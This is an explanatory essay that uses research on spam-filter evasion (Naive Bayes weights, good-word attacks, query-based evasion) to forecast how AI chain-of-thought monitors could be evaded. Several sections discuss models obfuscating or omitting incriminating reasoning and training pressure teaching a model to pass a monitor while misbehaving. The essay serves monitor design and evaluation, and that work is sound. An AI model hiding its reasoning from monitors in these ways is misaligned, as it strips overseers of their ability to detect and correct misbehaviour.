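# What decades of spam filter evasion predict for AI reasoning monitors under attack

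## How spam filters and reasoning monitors work, and what attacks them

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam (unwanted bulk email) and ham (legitimate email). Early filters used hand-written rules, such as blocking any message that opens with "Dear Friend". In the late 1990s, researchers began to train filters on mail that people had already sorted. Spammers began to rewrite their messages to get past these filters, and the two sides have adapted to each other ever since.

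Reasoning monitors are much newer than spam filters. Some language models write out their reasoning at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. A reasoning monitor is a second language model that reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring by language model as common practice for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

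Spam filters and reasoning monitors both decide whether to flag text, and that text may change in response to them. We have more than twenty years of evidence about what happens when it does for spam filters, but only a few years of evidence for reasoning monitors.

### How a filter scores a message

Naive Bayes was the most popular statistical filter in the early years. It starts from two piles of sorted mail, one of spam and one of ham, and records the features of each message: properties such as whether a given word appears. Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the features of a new message. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the message is spam:

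$$P(\text{spam} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{spam})\,P(x \mid \text{spam})}{P(x)}$$

The term that is hard to estimate is $P(x \mid \text{spam})$, the chance that a spam message has exactly this combination of features. With 500 yes-or-no features there are $2^{500}$ combinations, and no archive holds enough mail to estimate them all. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* that Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that each feature occurs independently of the others within spam, and likewise within ham. The assumption is plainly false, since "credit" and "card" often appear together, but it replaces one impossible estimate with $n$ easy ones, each made by counting how many spam or ham messages contain a given word.

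Now divide the formula for spam by the same formula for ham. The term $P(x)$ cancels, and taking logarithms turns the product of word probabilities into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{ham} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{ham})}$$

Each term in the sum is the weight of one feature, positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ham. The term in front of the sum is a starting score that depends only on how much of the mail is spam. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, note that the maximum entropy filter, another method, has the same form and differs only in how it sets the weights.

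The programmer Paul Graham published enough numbers from an inbox to try this by hand. In Graham (2002), *A Plan for Spam*, each word has a probability $p$ that a message containing it is spam, which Graham computed from about 4,000 messages of each kind. The weight of the word is then $\log(p/(1-p))$. Take the message "Very valuable investment, madam", and leave the headers aside:

| Word | Graham's probability | Weight (natural log) |
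|---|---|---|
| very | 0.148 | −1.75 |
| valuable | 0.823 | +1.54 |
| investment | 0.857 | +1.79 |
| madam | 0.99 | +4.60 |

The weights add up to about 6.2. Graham's method starts from even odds, so the starting score is zero. It blocks any message with a spam probability above 0.9, which corresponds to a total of about 2.2, so it blocks this one.

Suppose the sender adds one word, "perl", the name of a programming language. The word is common in Graham's ham and has a probability of 0.01, which gives it a weight of −4.60. The total drops to about 1.6 and the spam probability to 0.83, so the message is delivered with its sales pitch unchanged. A word that is common in ham and rare in spam is called a good word. Graham points out that "perl" would be neutral for someone who doesn't program, so the sender has to know or guess which words are good for each inbox.

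### False positives and missed spam

A filter can fail by blocking ham or by delivering spam. Its false positive rate is the share of ham that it blocks, and its recall is the share of spam that it catches. A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more ham.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Androutsopoulos and colleagues suppose that blocking a ham message is $\lambda$ times as bad as delivering a spam message. The best rule is then to block whenever the odds of spam exceed $\lambda$, or equivalently when the probability exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A threshold of 0.999 is therefore right if losing one ham message is as bad as delivering 999 spams, which is reasonable for a filter that deletes what it blocks. If the filter instead returns the message and asks the sender to try a private address, they suggest $\lambda = 9$ and a threshold of 0.9, because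 a mistake then means a minute of work for the sender.

Graham treated losing a legitimate email as ten times as bad as receiving a spam, and counted every appearance of a word in legitimate email twice to make false positives less likely. He adds that people check the spam folder less as a filter improves, so each remaining false positive does more harm. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett doubts that researchers can know how harmful each kind of error is, because the harm varies from user to user. To avoid estimating it, researchers often fix the false positive rate, without which a recall figure means little, and compare filters on the spam they miss. Lowd and Meek set the rate at 10%.

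### What a reasoning monitor reads and returns

Reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought through reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes models that learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before they respond. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the resulting text is useful for oversight because the reward normally depends only on the final answer. Training penalises an answer that reveals bad intent but doesn't directly penalise the chain of thought, which may still reveal it.

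The monitor usually receives more than the chain of thought. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, the monitor is given the task the agent was supposed to do, an instruction about what to look for, and a transcript of the run. It returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that someone should flag the run. METR then sets the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs. Internally, the monitor is nothing like a table of word weights, but it does the same job of turning text into a score, and somebody still has to choose the threshold.

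The same false-alarm arithmetic applies to reasoning monitors. Suppose ten of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour and a monitor catches eight of them. At a 5% false positive rate, it also flags about 500 innocent runs. As with blocked email, whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful if a flag only makes the agent try the step again. If every flag goes to a person, 500 is a lot to review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that runs from probes on a model's internal activations, through a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, to a human response.

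*Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as they intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is a property of the system being watched, so even a good monitor can fail if the system's text contains no sign of what it is doing.

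### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the item without changing the classifier. Adding "perl" to a sales pitch is one example. Fawcett collected others from spam of the early 2000s, such as putting stray punctuation inside a word ("v.ia.g.ra") or splitting it with invisible HTML comments. These tricks keep a simple filter from matching the word, though a person can still read it.

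How well a spammer can do this depends on what they can find out about the filter. Lowd and Meek call an attack passive if it gets no feedback from the filter. The spammer guesses which words will help, perhaps picking ones that are common in newspapers and absent from old spam. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to an account the filter protects and sees how each one is labeled. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observe in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that any visible response, even "Request denied", helps an attacker work out what a system accepts. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen test messages.

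Poisoning corrupts the data a classifier learns from. Many filters keep training on new mail, so a spammer who gets chosen messages into the training data can shift the filter's weights. Barreno and colleagues distinguish attackers who want the filter to let bad items in from those who want it to make so many mistakes, including blocking legitimate mail, that the administrator switches it off. They warn that continuous training gives an attacker more opportunities, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

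The same terms apply to reasoning monitors with some adjustment. Evasion means that a run containing misbehaviour passes the monitor. One way this can happen is obfuscation, where the reasoning text no longer reveals the misbehaviour it accompanies. Poisoning requires training data to corrupt, and many monitors have none of their own because researchers have mostly given written instructions to an existing language model. A developer who retrains a monitor on past transcripts creates data that an attacker could poison.

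### Three sources of pressure on a monitor

Spam comes from people with something to sell, but the pressure on a chain of thought to evade its monitor can come from an outside user, the training process, or the model that writes it.

An outside user who wants a model's help with a crime is the attacker most like a spammer. This user controls part of what the model reads, and so has some influence over what it writes. If the system refuses flagged requests, the user can also learn from each refusal what gets flagged.

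Even without an attacker, training can change what a model writes in its chain of thought. Any reward or penalty that does this is called training pressure. If the reward depends partly on whether a monitor passes the chain of thought, a model can earn the same reward by behaving well or by misbehaving while writing text that the monitor passes. Korbak and colleagues describe several less obvious sources of training pressure. A developer may grade only the final answers, but the same network writes the answer and the chain of thought, so habits from one can carry over to the other. A developer may also use a monitor to find training tasks that a model can cheat on, repair them and train again. After enough rounds, only the cheating that the monitor missed remains. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, reasoning that enough of this pressure should degrade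 monitorability.

A model can also learn from its training data or instructions that someone monitors its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider it possible that future models will respond by omitting incriminating steps or deliberately obfuscating them. This could happen even if nobody ever rewarded the model for passing a monitor.

These pressures differ greatly in how much feedback the attacker gets. A user can send as many queries as an account allows. Training on a monitor's verdicts resembles an active attack with an enormous number of automatic queries. A model that only suspects it is being monitored gets no verdicts back, so it is closer to the passive spammer, who picks words from a newspaper without feedback from the filter. These comparisons are an inference from Lowd and Meek's definitions, which were written about spammers. They matter because the spam literature treats attacks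 with and without feedback as different problems.

### Adversarial change and drift

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett recalls that in April 2003, sellers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes and then stopped. The word "christmas" becomes much more common late in the year. Researchers call this concept drift and have built learning methods that adapt to it, typically by giving recent data more influence.

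Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explained in *Adversarial Classification* why learners built for drift are not enough against spammers. Such learners allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. Under drift, the spam of month $t$ follows some distribution $P_t(x \mid \text{spam})$ whichever filter is running. With an adversary, the distribution also depends on the filter in use, $C$, and becomes $P_t(x \mid \text{spam}, C)$.

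Suppose engineers test a new filter on last month's mail and it catches nearly all the spam. If spam changes only through drift, that test predicts next month's results fairly well and becomes outdated slowly. If spammers are adapting, they wrote last month's spam to get past the old filter, and releasing the new one gives them a reason to change it. Dalvi and colleagues therefore model the contest as a game in which each side weighs what it stands to gain and lose.

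Reasoning monitors face both drift and adversarial change. Korbak and colleagues worry that more reinforcement learning could make chains of thought less like readable English, that a length penalty could remove steps a monitor needs, and that new architectures could reason in internal numbers and write little of it down. All of these changes could happen without a monitor, so even the effect of a length penalty, which is a training pressure, counts as drift. A change is adversarial in Dalvi and colleagues' sense if it depends on the classifier, even if nobody intends it. A loop in which a developer repairs the tasks a monitor flagged and then trains again is therefore adversarial.

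A fall in a monitor's recall does not by itself show whether the cause is drift or text that changes in response to the monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties behind monitorability are weakening. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining on recent transcripts is a natural response to drift, but if the text is changing in response to the monitor, retraining may help only until the next adaptation.

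### Why spam is a candidate guide

Dalvi and colleagues list spam alongside other arms races such as fraud detection, network intrusion and web search, where site owners manipulate pages to climb the rankings. Spam stands out because outsiders can study it. Anybody with an email address can collect spam, whereas companies do not publish their fraud records, as Fawcett complained. Spam filters and reasoning monitors also share three difficulties. The proportion of bad items varies, false alarms and misses do unequal harm, and the opponent adapts.

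Spam and written reasoning must also both serve a purpose besides getting past a classifier, and the comparison depends most on this similarity. It is why Graham was optimistic in 2002. Spammers could get around any other barrier, but they had to deliver a sales pitch, and a message bland enough to pass the filter would sell very little. Korbak and colleagues make a related argument about hard tasks. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which acts as working memory. If the model needs the text to do the task, there is a limit to how much the text can change.

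They caution that a model may write out only the innocent part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. The spam record can help measure how much an email can be disguised before it no longer serves the spammer's purpose, but applying the result to chains of thought is a forecast.

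## What theory says about the cost of evading a classifier

Disguising a spam message can weaken its sales pitch, so theorists have asked how much an attacker must weaken the pitch to get past a filter, and how much the attacker must first learn about the filter.

### The cheapest disguise

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues devised, a spammer starts with the message they would most like to send and can change its features at a price. The price may be effort, or sales lost because the pitch reads worse. The gap is the distance between the message's score and the filter's threshold. If change $j$ lowers the score by $r_j$ and costs $c_j$, the spammer looks for the set of changes $S$ that solves

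$$\min_S \sum_{j \in S} c_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in S} r_j \ge \text{gap}$$

The spammer then compares this minimum cost with the gain from getting the message delivered. If the cost is higher, the spammer leaves the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

Suppose a message's score must fall by 2.4 to pass the filter, and the spammer has three possible changes. One lowers the score by 1.5 and costs 3, and the other two each lower it by 1.2 and cost 2. No single change is enough. The large change and one small one would work at a cost of 5, but the two small changes lower the score by exactly 2.4 and cost only 4, so they are the lowest-cost evasion. A spammer will make them if a delivered message brings a gain of 5, but not if it brings a gain of 3.

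With a gap of 1.4, the single large change would have the lowest total cost, even though it achieves less per unit of cost. Cases like this make the problem NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. This difficulty does not protect filters in practice. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps, which let a computer build up the answer from smaller gaps, and their slowest test took about half a second per email.

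The example also gives a lower bound on the cost of evasion. The most efficient change lowers the score by 0.6 per unit of cost, so closing a gap of 2.4 must cost at least 2.4/0.6 = 4. If that bound exceeds the spammer's gain, no evasion is worth its cost. A defender can therefore deter evasion without making it impossible, either by widening the gap or by relying on features that cost more to change.

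### A filter that expects the disguise

Dalvi and colleagues then let the filter respond. Write $A(x)$ for the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. When a message $x'$ arrives, the new filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

A message that scores just below the threshold and contains several good words is now suspicious, because disguised spam would look like that.

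They tested both filters on 2,412 ham messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A delivered spam message was worth 20 to the spammer, and each added or replaced word cost 1. In a third version, the spammer paid 0.1 per added character. These are the results when blocking a ham message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message:

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects disguises |
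|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The new filter caught about as much disguised spam as the ordinary filter had caught when the spam was undisguised. It blocked one legitimate message in the synonym test and none in the other tests.

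These numbers depend on an assumption of full information. Each side knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer knows every weight in the ordinary filter. The spammer also mistakenly believes that the ordinary filter is still running, and the new filter is built with exact knowledge of how the spammer will act on that belief. A spammer with different costs would send different messages, so the drop from 481 misses to 93 is close to a best case for the defender.

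Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with the spammer learning a new model of the filter in each. In the word-adding version, the filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the game ran. The spammer added good words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer dropped them. The words then became good again, and the spammer went back to them.

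### Learning about the filter by querying it

Real spammers can't read a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how well an attacker can do with queries alone. Their attacker knows which features the filter measures, has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to see the verdict. The cost of a message $x$ depends on how far it is from the ideal spam message $x^a$:

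$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of $a(x)$ among all messages that the filter passes. In the example above it is 4. A class of filters is learnable within a factor $k$ if some method always finds a passing message that costs at most $k$ times this minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the description of the filter and the two starting messages.

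Some filters are not learnable in this sense. If a filter passes only two messages and the attacker has the one less useful to them, they can find the other only by guessing among exponentially many possibilities. Such a filter would also be useless for email, because it would block nearly all legitimate messages.

Linear filters, which add up feature weights as Naive Bayes does, are much easier to attack. Suppose first that the features are continuous, so the attacker can raise or lower them by any amount. The attacker starts with the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the passing message until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have nonzero weight. The attacker then repeatedly halves the range between that feature's old and new values to find a message almost exactly on the threshold.

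The attacker then moves this message one unit off the threshold and measures how far each other feature has to move to bring it back. A feature that has to move half as far has twice the weight. Once the attacker knows the relative weights, the best plan is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that this gets as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes. Twenty halvings shrink a search range to a millionth of its size, so a filter with 1,000 features takes tens of thousands of queries.

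### Words that are present or absent

Many spam filters record only whether a word appears, so an attacker can't keep increasing one feature until the message passes. Finding out which words matter is also harder. To detect a word's effect, the attacker needs two messages that differ only in that word and get different verdicts. If no such pair exists, the word never affects a verdict and the attacker can ignore it.

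Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, a filter might block any score above 11 and have three words that weigh 3, 5 and 8 and a fourth that weighs 0.5. The fourth word can change a verdict only if some of the others add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. If the threshold were 10, no combination would add up to it, and the fourth word would never matter. Deciding whether some numbers in a set add up to a given total is an NP-complete problem called subset sum, and it remains hard even for somebody who can read all the weights.

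An attacker doesn't need an exact solution, however. Suppose every added or removed word is equally undesirable to the attacker. The attacker starts with a message that passes the filter and lists every word change that separates it from the ideal spam. They then shorten the list by undoing one change or replacing two changes with one new one, as long as the filter still passes the result. Lowd and Meek prove that when neither step works any more, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass the filter.

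To see why, suppose the attacker is stuck at seven changes when three different ones would be enough. Those three together close the gap $g$, so the best of them lowers the score by at least $g/3$. Dropping any of the seven would make the message fail, so the weakest six together lower the score by less than $g$, and the weakest two by less than $g/3$. The attacker could therefore swap those two for that one strong change and still pass, which means they weren't stuck. The full proof also covers the case where the two sets of changes overlap.

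The guarantee covers only uniform costs, so it wouldn't apply to a spammer who would rather lose an adjective than the product's name. On real spam filters, the method did better than the guarantee. In the cases where it could start, its evasions never cost more than 1.5 times the minimum.

### Curved boundaries and other measures of cost

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory from linear filters, which divide messages with a flat boundary, to filters where either the blocked messages or the passing messages form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. One such filter is an anomaly detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

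Suppose the blocked set is convex and messages have $D$ continuous features. Their attacker sets a limit on the total change to the original message and sends up to $2D$ queries, each of which moves one feature up or down by the full limit. If the filter blocks them all, it must also block every other message within the limit, because each one is a weighted average of the blocked queries. If one passes, the attacker has found an evasion. Either result narrows the range for the smallest change that evades the filter, and the attacker can then try a new limit. The attacker never has to map the boundary of the blocked set, which can take exponentially many queries for convex sets in general.

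When the passing set is convex, the attacker needs a slower method based on random walks. The number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$, which is polynomial but comes to about ten billion for 100 features, before constant factors.

These results assume that costs add up across features. If cost is instead the straight-line distance from the ideal message, spreading a change over many features lowers its cost, and the $2D$ test messages no longer enclose every message within the budget. Nelson and colleagues prove that when the blocked set is convex, getting within any fixed factor of the minimum cost can then take exponentially many queries. For 1,000 features and a factor of two, their formula gives at least $10^{62}$ queries in the worst case. Evading the same kind of filter at near-minimal cost can therefore be easy or, in the worst case, infeasible, depending on how costs combine across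 features.

A real spammer's problem is harder than the theoretical one in some ways and easier in another. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a spammer has to send actual emails, and it may be hard to write one with exactly the features a query calls for. A filter may also measure hundreds of thousands of words, so even a number of queries proportional to the number of features could be too many. But spammers can stop at the first message that gets past the filter and is good enough for their purposes, so a proof that nobody can efficiently find a near-optimal evasion doesn't rule out finding an acceptable one.

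### Filters that choose at random

The attacks discussed so far assume that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same message. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study filters whose verdicts can vary. They first show that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from its verdicts, since the same learning algorithm works for both. The copy is accurate on ordinary mail but may not be accurate on the odd messages an attacker might construct.

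A defender can make copying harder by training two classifiers and picking one at random for each message. Let $\Delta$ be the share of messages on which the two disagree, and $p$ the probability of using the first. The attacker's best copy has an error rate of $\Delta \min(p, 1-p)$. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of messages and the defender picks each half the time, the best copy is wrong on 5% of messages.

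Whether choosing randomly between two classifiers helps depends on the attack. If the attacker wants to get one chosen message through, Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should always choose each classifier with equal probability. An attacker who has evaded one classifier then succeeds with probability $1 - \Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the probability that the two disagree on a message. But accurate classifiers rarely disagree. Two that are each wrong 2% of the time disagree on at most 4% of messages, so the attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time, assuming a disguised message is no more likely than an ordinary one to split them. If the attacker tampers with messages indiscriminately, the defender usually does best to use the more accurate classifier every time. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to the indiscriminate case, and fraudulent emails written for a particular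 victim closer to the targeted one.

Later work on image classifiers is more favourable to randomness. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that if neither attacker nor defender randomises, their game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would keep. They also prove that some randomised classifier outperforms any given deterministic one. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, their randomised defence classified 55% of images correctly under a strong adaptive attack, compared with 42% for a common method that trains on attacked images. Their adversary alters each image individually, so it is closer to Vorobeychik and Li's targeted attacker than to a bulk spammer.

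A defender may get some of the same benefit from secrecy. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that an attacker needs many queries if the classifier's boundary varies a lot with the training data and the random choices made in training, and the attacker knows neither. Such a classifier can still give the same input the same verdict every time. This consistency matters if an attacker can resubmit a blocked item. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) offers another way to get consistency, for classifiers that add random noise to their input. The defender can draw several sets of noise in advance and take a majority vote, which keeps the original performance and makes the verdict on any given input fixed.

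### What carries over to reasoning monitors

None of these theorems covers a language model that reads a chain of thought. Such a model has no fixed list of features with a weight for each, and nobody has shown that the texts it flags form a convex set. But the cost of changing the text, the number of queries and the value of success still matter for a reasoning monitor. What follows is inferred from the spam theory, and no experiment on monitors has established it.

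Disguising its chain of thought hurts a reasoning model mainly by lowering its performance when the disguise leaves out or rewords something the task requires. If Korbak and colleagues are right that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing, this loss should be large for hard tasks and small for misbehaviour that needs little thought. A monitor would then degrade first on the easy kinds of misbehaviour, even if its average recall barely changed.

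Training a model on a monitor's verdicts involves far more queries than a provider has to allow an outside user. Training changes the model's general behaviour rather than a single message, and it doesn't carry out Lowd and Meek's search. Still, a defence that relies on attackers needing many queries should help much more against users than against training pressure.

The developer partly controls the value of successful evasion. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, this value is the difference between what the adversary gains when an item passes and when the filter catches it. Penalising flagged reasoning more heavily widens that difference, so disguises that take more effort become worthwhile. A heavier penalty also makes good behaviour more attractive, an option the game leaves out because its spammer always has spam to send. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether training finds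 honest solutions to the task before it finds easy disguises.

Huang and colleagues suggest that it is more practical to measure how far an attacker can reduce the adversarial cost with a fixed number of queries than to find the minimal cost. Testers could give a model a fixed amount of training against a monitor's verdicts, then measure how much task performance it loses in learning to pass. Even if evasion were always possible, a monitor would still be useful if a model could pass it only by becoming much worse at the task.

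## Laboratory attacks on spam filters, with and without feedback

The theorems about queries assume an attacker who can send a filter any message and see the verdict. In 2004, researchers began to test how much seeing verdicts helps against working filters, and how well an attacker can do by guessing. Most of their attacks keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words around it. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) had pointed out that the only ways past a Bayesian filter are to add good words or use fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both but had not yet succeeded.

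### Random words and common words

The least informed attacker adds random words and hopes some of them are good. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes trying this in 2004 against POPFile, an open-source filter, which delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. Lowd and Meek later found that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Most email was spam by then, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so a random word was more likely to be bad than good.

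Graham-Cumming then repeated the attack with feedback. Each message carried a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that got through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

The words, which included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", were specific to that user. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott for a conference in Berkshire. In the same thread, Montanaro (2004) noted that an attacker could have skipped the 10,000 messages and taken words from the target's web pages and public posts. Either method is too much work for a spammer who wants to reach millions of inboxes, each with its own good words, so a filter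 shared by a whole organisation is a better target.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a better guess than random words, also in 2004. They took a two-line advertisement for anti-spyware software and added words from a list of common English words, leaving out the spammy ones. For each number of added words they made 1,000 versions and ran them through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They did the same with random dictionary words. This is how many of each 1,000 versions SpamBayes classified as ham:

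| Words added | Random dictionary words | Common English words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 |

SpamBayes can also label a message "unsure", as it did for 984 of the 1,000 messages with 50 common words. CRM114 caught every message in both tests. The common words pushed its typical score further towards spam, which Wittel and Wu thought might be because CRM114 treated some sequences of those words as signs of spam.

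SpamBayes developers questioned the test in a mailing-list thread, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004). Pitt objected that the test message had lost nearly all the header information that real email picks up in transit and that filters use as evidence. With so little else to judge, a hundred harmless words could easily dominate the score. Meyer reran the attack and got 319 of 1,000 messages through with 50 common words and 781 with 100. However, Meyer's copy of the advertisement started with a spam score of about 0.93, while Wittel and Wu's started at 1.0, so Meyer's needed a smaller drop to get through. Common words can get a message with few headers past SpamBayes, but neither test measured how well they work on spam with full headers.

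### Finding good words with queries

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* compares attackers with and without feedback on the same filters. They trained a Naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004. The filters used just under 290,000 features, including words and header details. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first eight days of May. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate messages, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

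They also rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding good words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. A filter is weaker if an attacker needs fewer words to reach that total.

The passive attacker in this experiment has a collection of ordinary English text and an archive of recent spam. Adding the most frequent English words works poorly, and takes between 845 and 2,110 of them. Picking words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam works much better. With the best choice of English text, this takes 112 words against a Naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter.

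An active attacker would usually learn nothing by adding one word to an ordinary spam message and sending it, because a typical good word lowers the score by only about 0.02 and the filter would still block the message. The attacker therefore starts with a message that passes and changes it one word at a time until the filter blocks it, much as in the theoretical attack on linear filters. The last two versions differ by a single word, so the blocked one is just above the threshold. The attacker can then test a word by adding it to the blocked version, and the word is good if the message now passes.

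Lowd and Meek tried two attacks based on this idea. The cheaper one stops as soon as it has found enough good words. The more expensive one looks for the strongest good words by testing them against bad words. If a message that is barely spam passes after the attacker adds one bad word and one good word, the good word must outweigh the bad one. These are the numbers of words needed to get half of blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets:

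| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table shows only the passive attacker's best result against each filter, after some effort comparing word frequencies. Words chosen from Reuters news articles worked best against Naive Bayes, but it took 735 of them against maximum entropy. Words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, worked best against maximum entropy and worst against Naive Bayes. Without feedback, a spammer can't tell which list will work best against the target filter.

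Some feedback helped attackers more than careful guessing did. Against the maximum entropy filter, about 4,000 queries cut the number of words attackers needed from 149 to 20, and another 65,000 cut it only to 9. Returns diminished less sharply against Naive Bayes, where each step roughly halved the number of words, but the second step took about twenty times as many queries as the first.

In a separate test, Lowd and Meek added words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message until it passed the filter or they had added 100. Naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the lists came from the attack that needed fewer queries, and 87% less when the lists contained the best words. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less with either kind of list.

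Lowd and Meek's other experiment, in *Adversarial Learning*, used the same mail to test their method for disguising one particular message with as few word changes as possible. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the method needed a median of 261,000 queries against Naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 words cut these to about 24,000 and 10,000. The disguise got only slightly worse, with the median number of changed words rising from 23 to between 31 and 34 for Naive Bayes and from 10 to 12 for maximum entropy.

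The attack could not get started in 16% of runs against Naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, because swapping words in the body of the email never produced the pair of nearly identical messages the attacker needs. Lowd and Meek expected a real attacker could get around this by starting from different emails.

Whether an attack is worth this many queries depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming advised cutting off the feedback by blocking remote images and not telling senders that a message has bounced, but a spammer can still open an account with the same provider and check its inbox. Lowd and Meek also considered making the filter give inconsistent answers, but they expected attackers to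 repeat each query and average the results.

### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than Naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. It also resisted the best passive attack slightly better. But an attacker who could query the filter needed only about a third as many words to beat maximum entropy as to beat Naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek attribute this to how the two filters set their weights. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately. Maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to classify the training mail as well as possible, and this gave some words very large weights. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, so adding that word alone lowered a typical spam message's score by nearly two thirds of the amount needed to get past the filter. The strongest good word for Naive Bayes had a weight of −0.13.

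The average good word was about equally strong in both filters. An attacker who guesses will rarely pick the few very strong words, so these do little harm until someone can search for them. A test on ordinary mail, or even one with a passive attacker, can therefore miss the weakness.

Lowd and Meek then trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks needed 60% to 100% more words to beat it, but it was still easier to beat than Naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped further, but with lower accuracy on ordinary mail. They also briefly tried a false positive rate of 5%, which made both filters more vulnerable. This is expected, since with a higher threshold, blocked spam needs a smaller drop in score to get through.

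### Tests on neural filters

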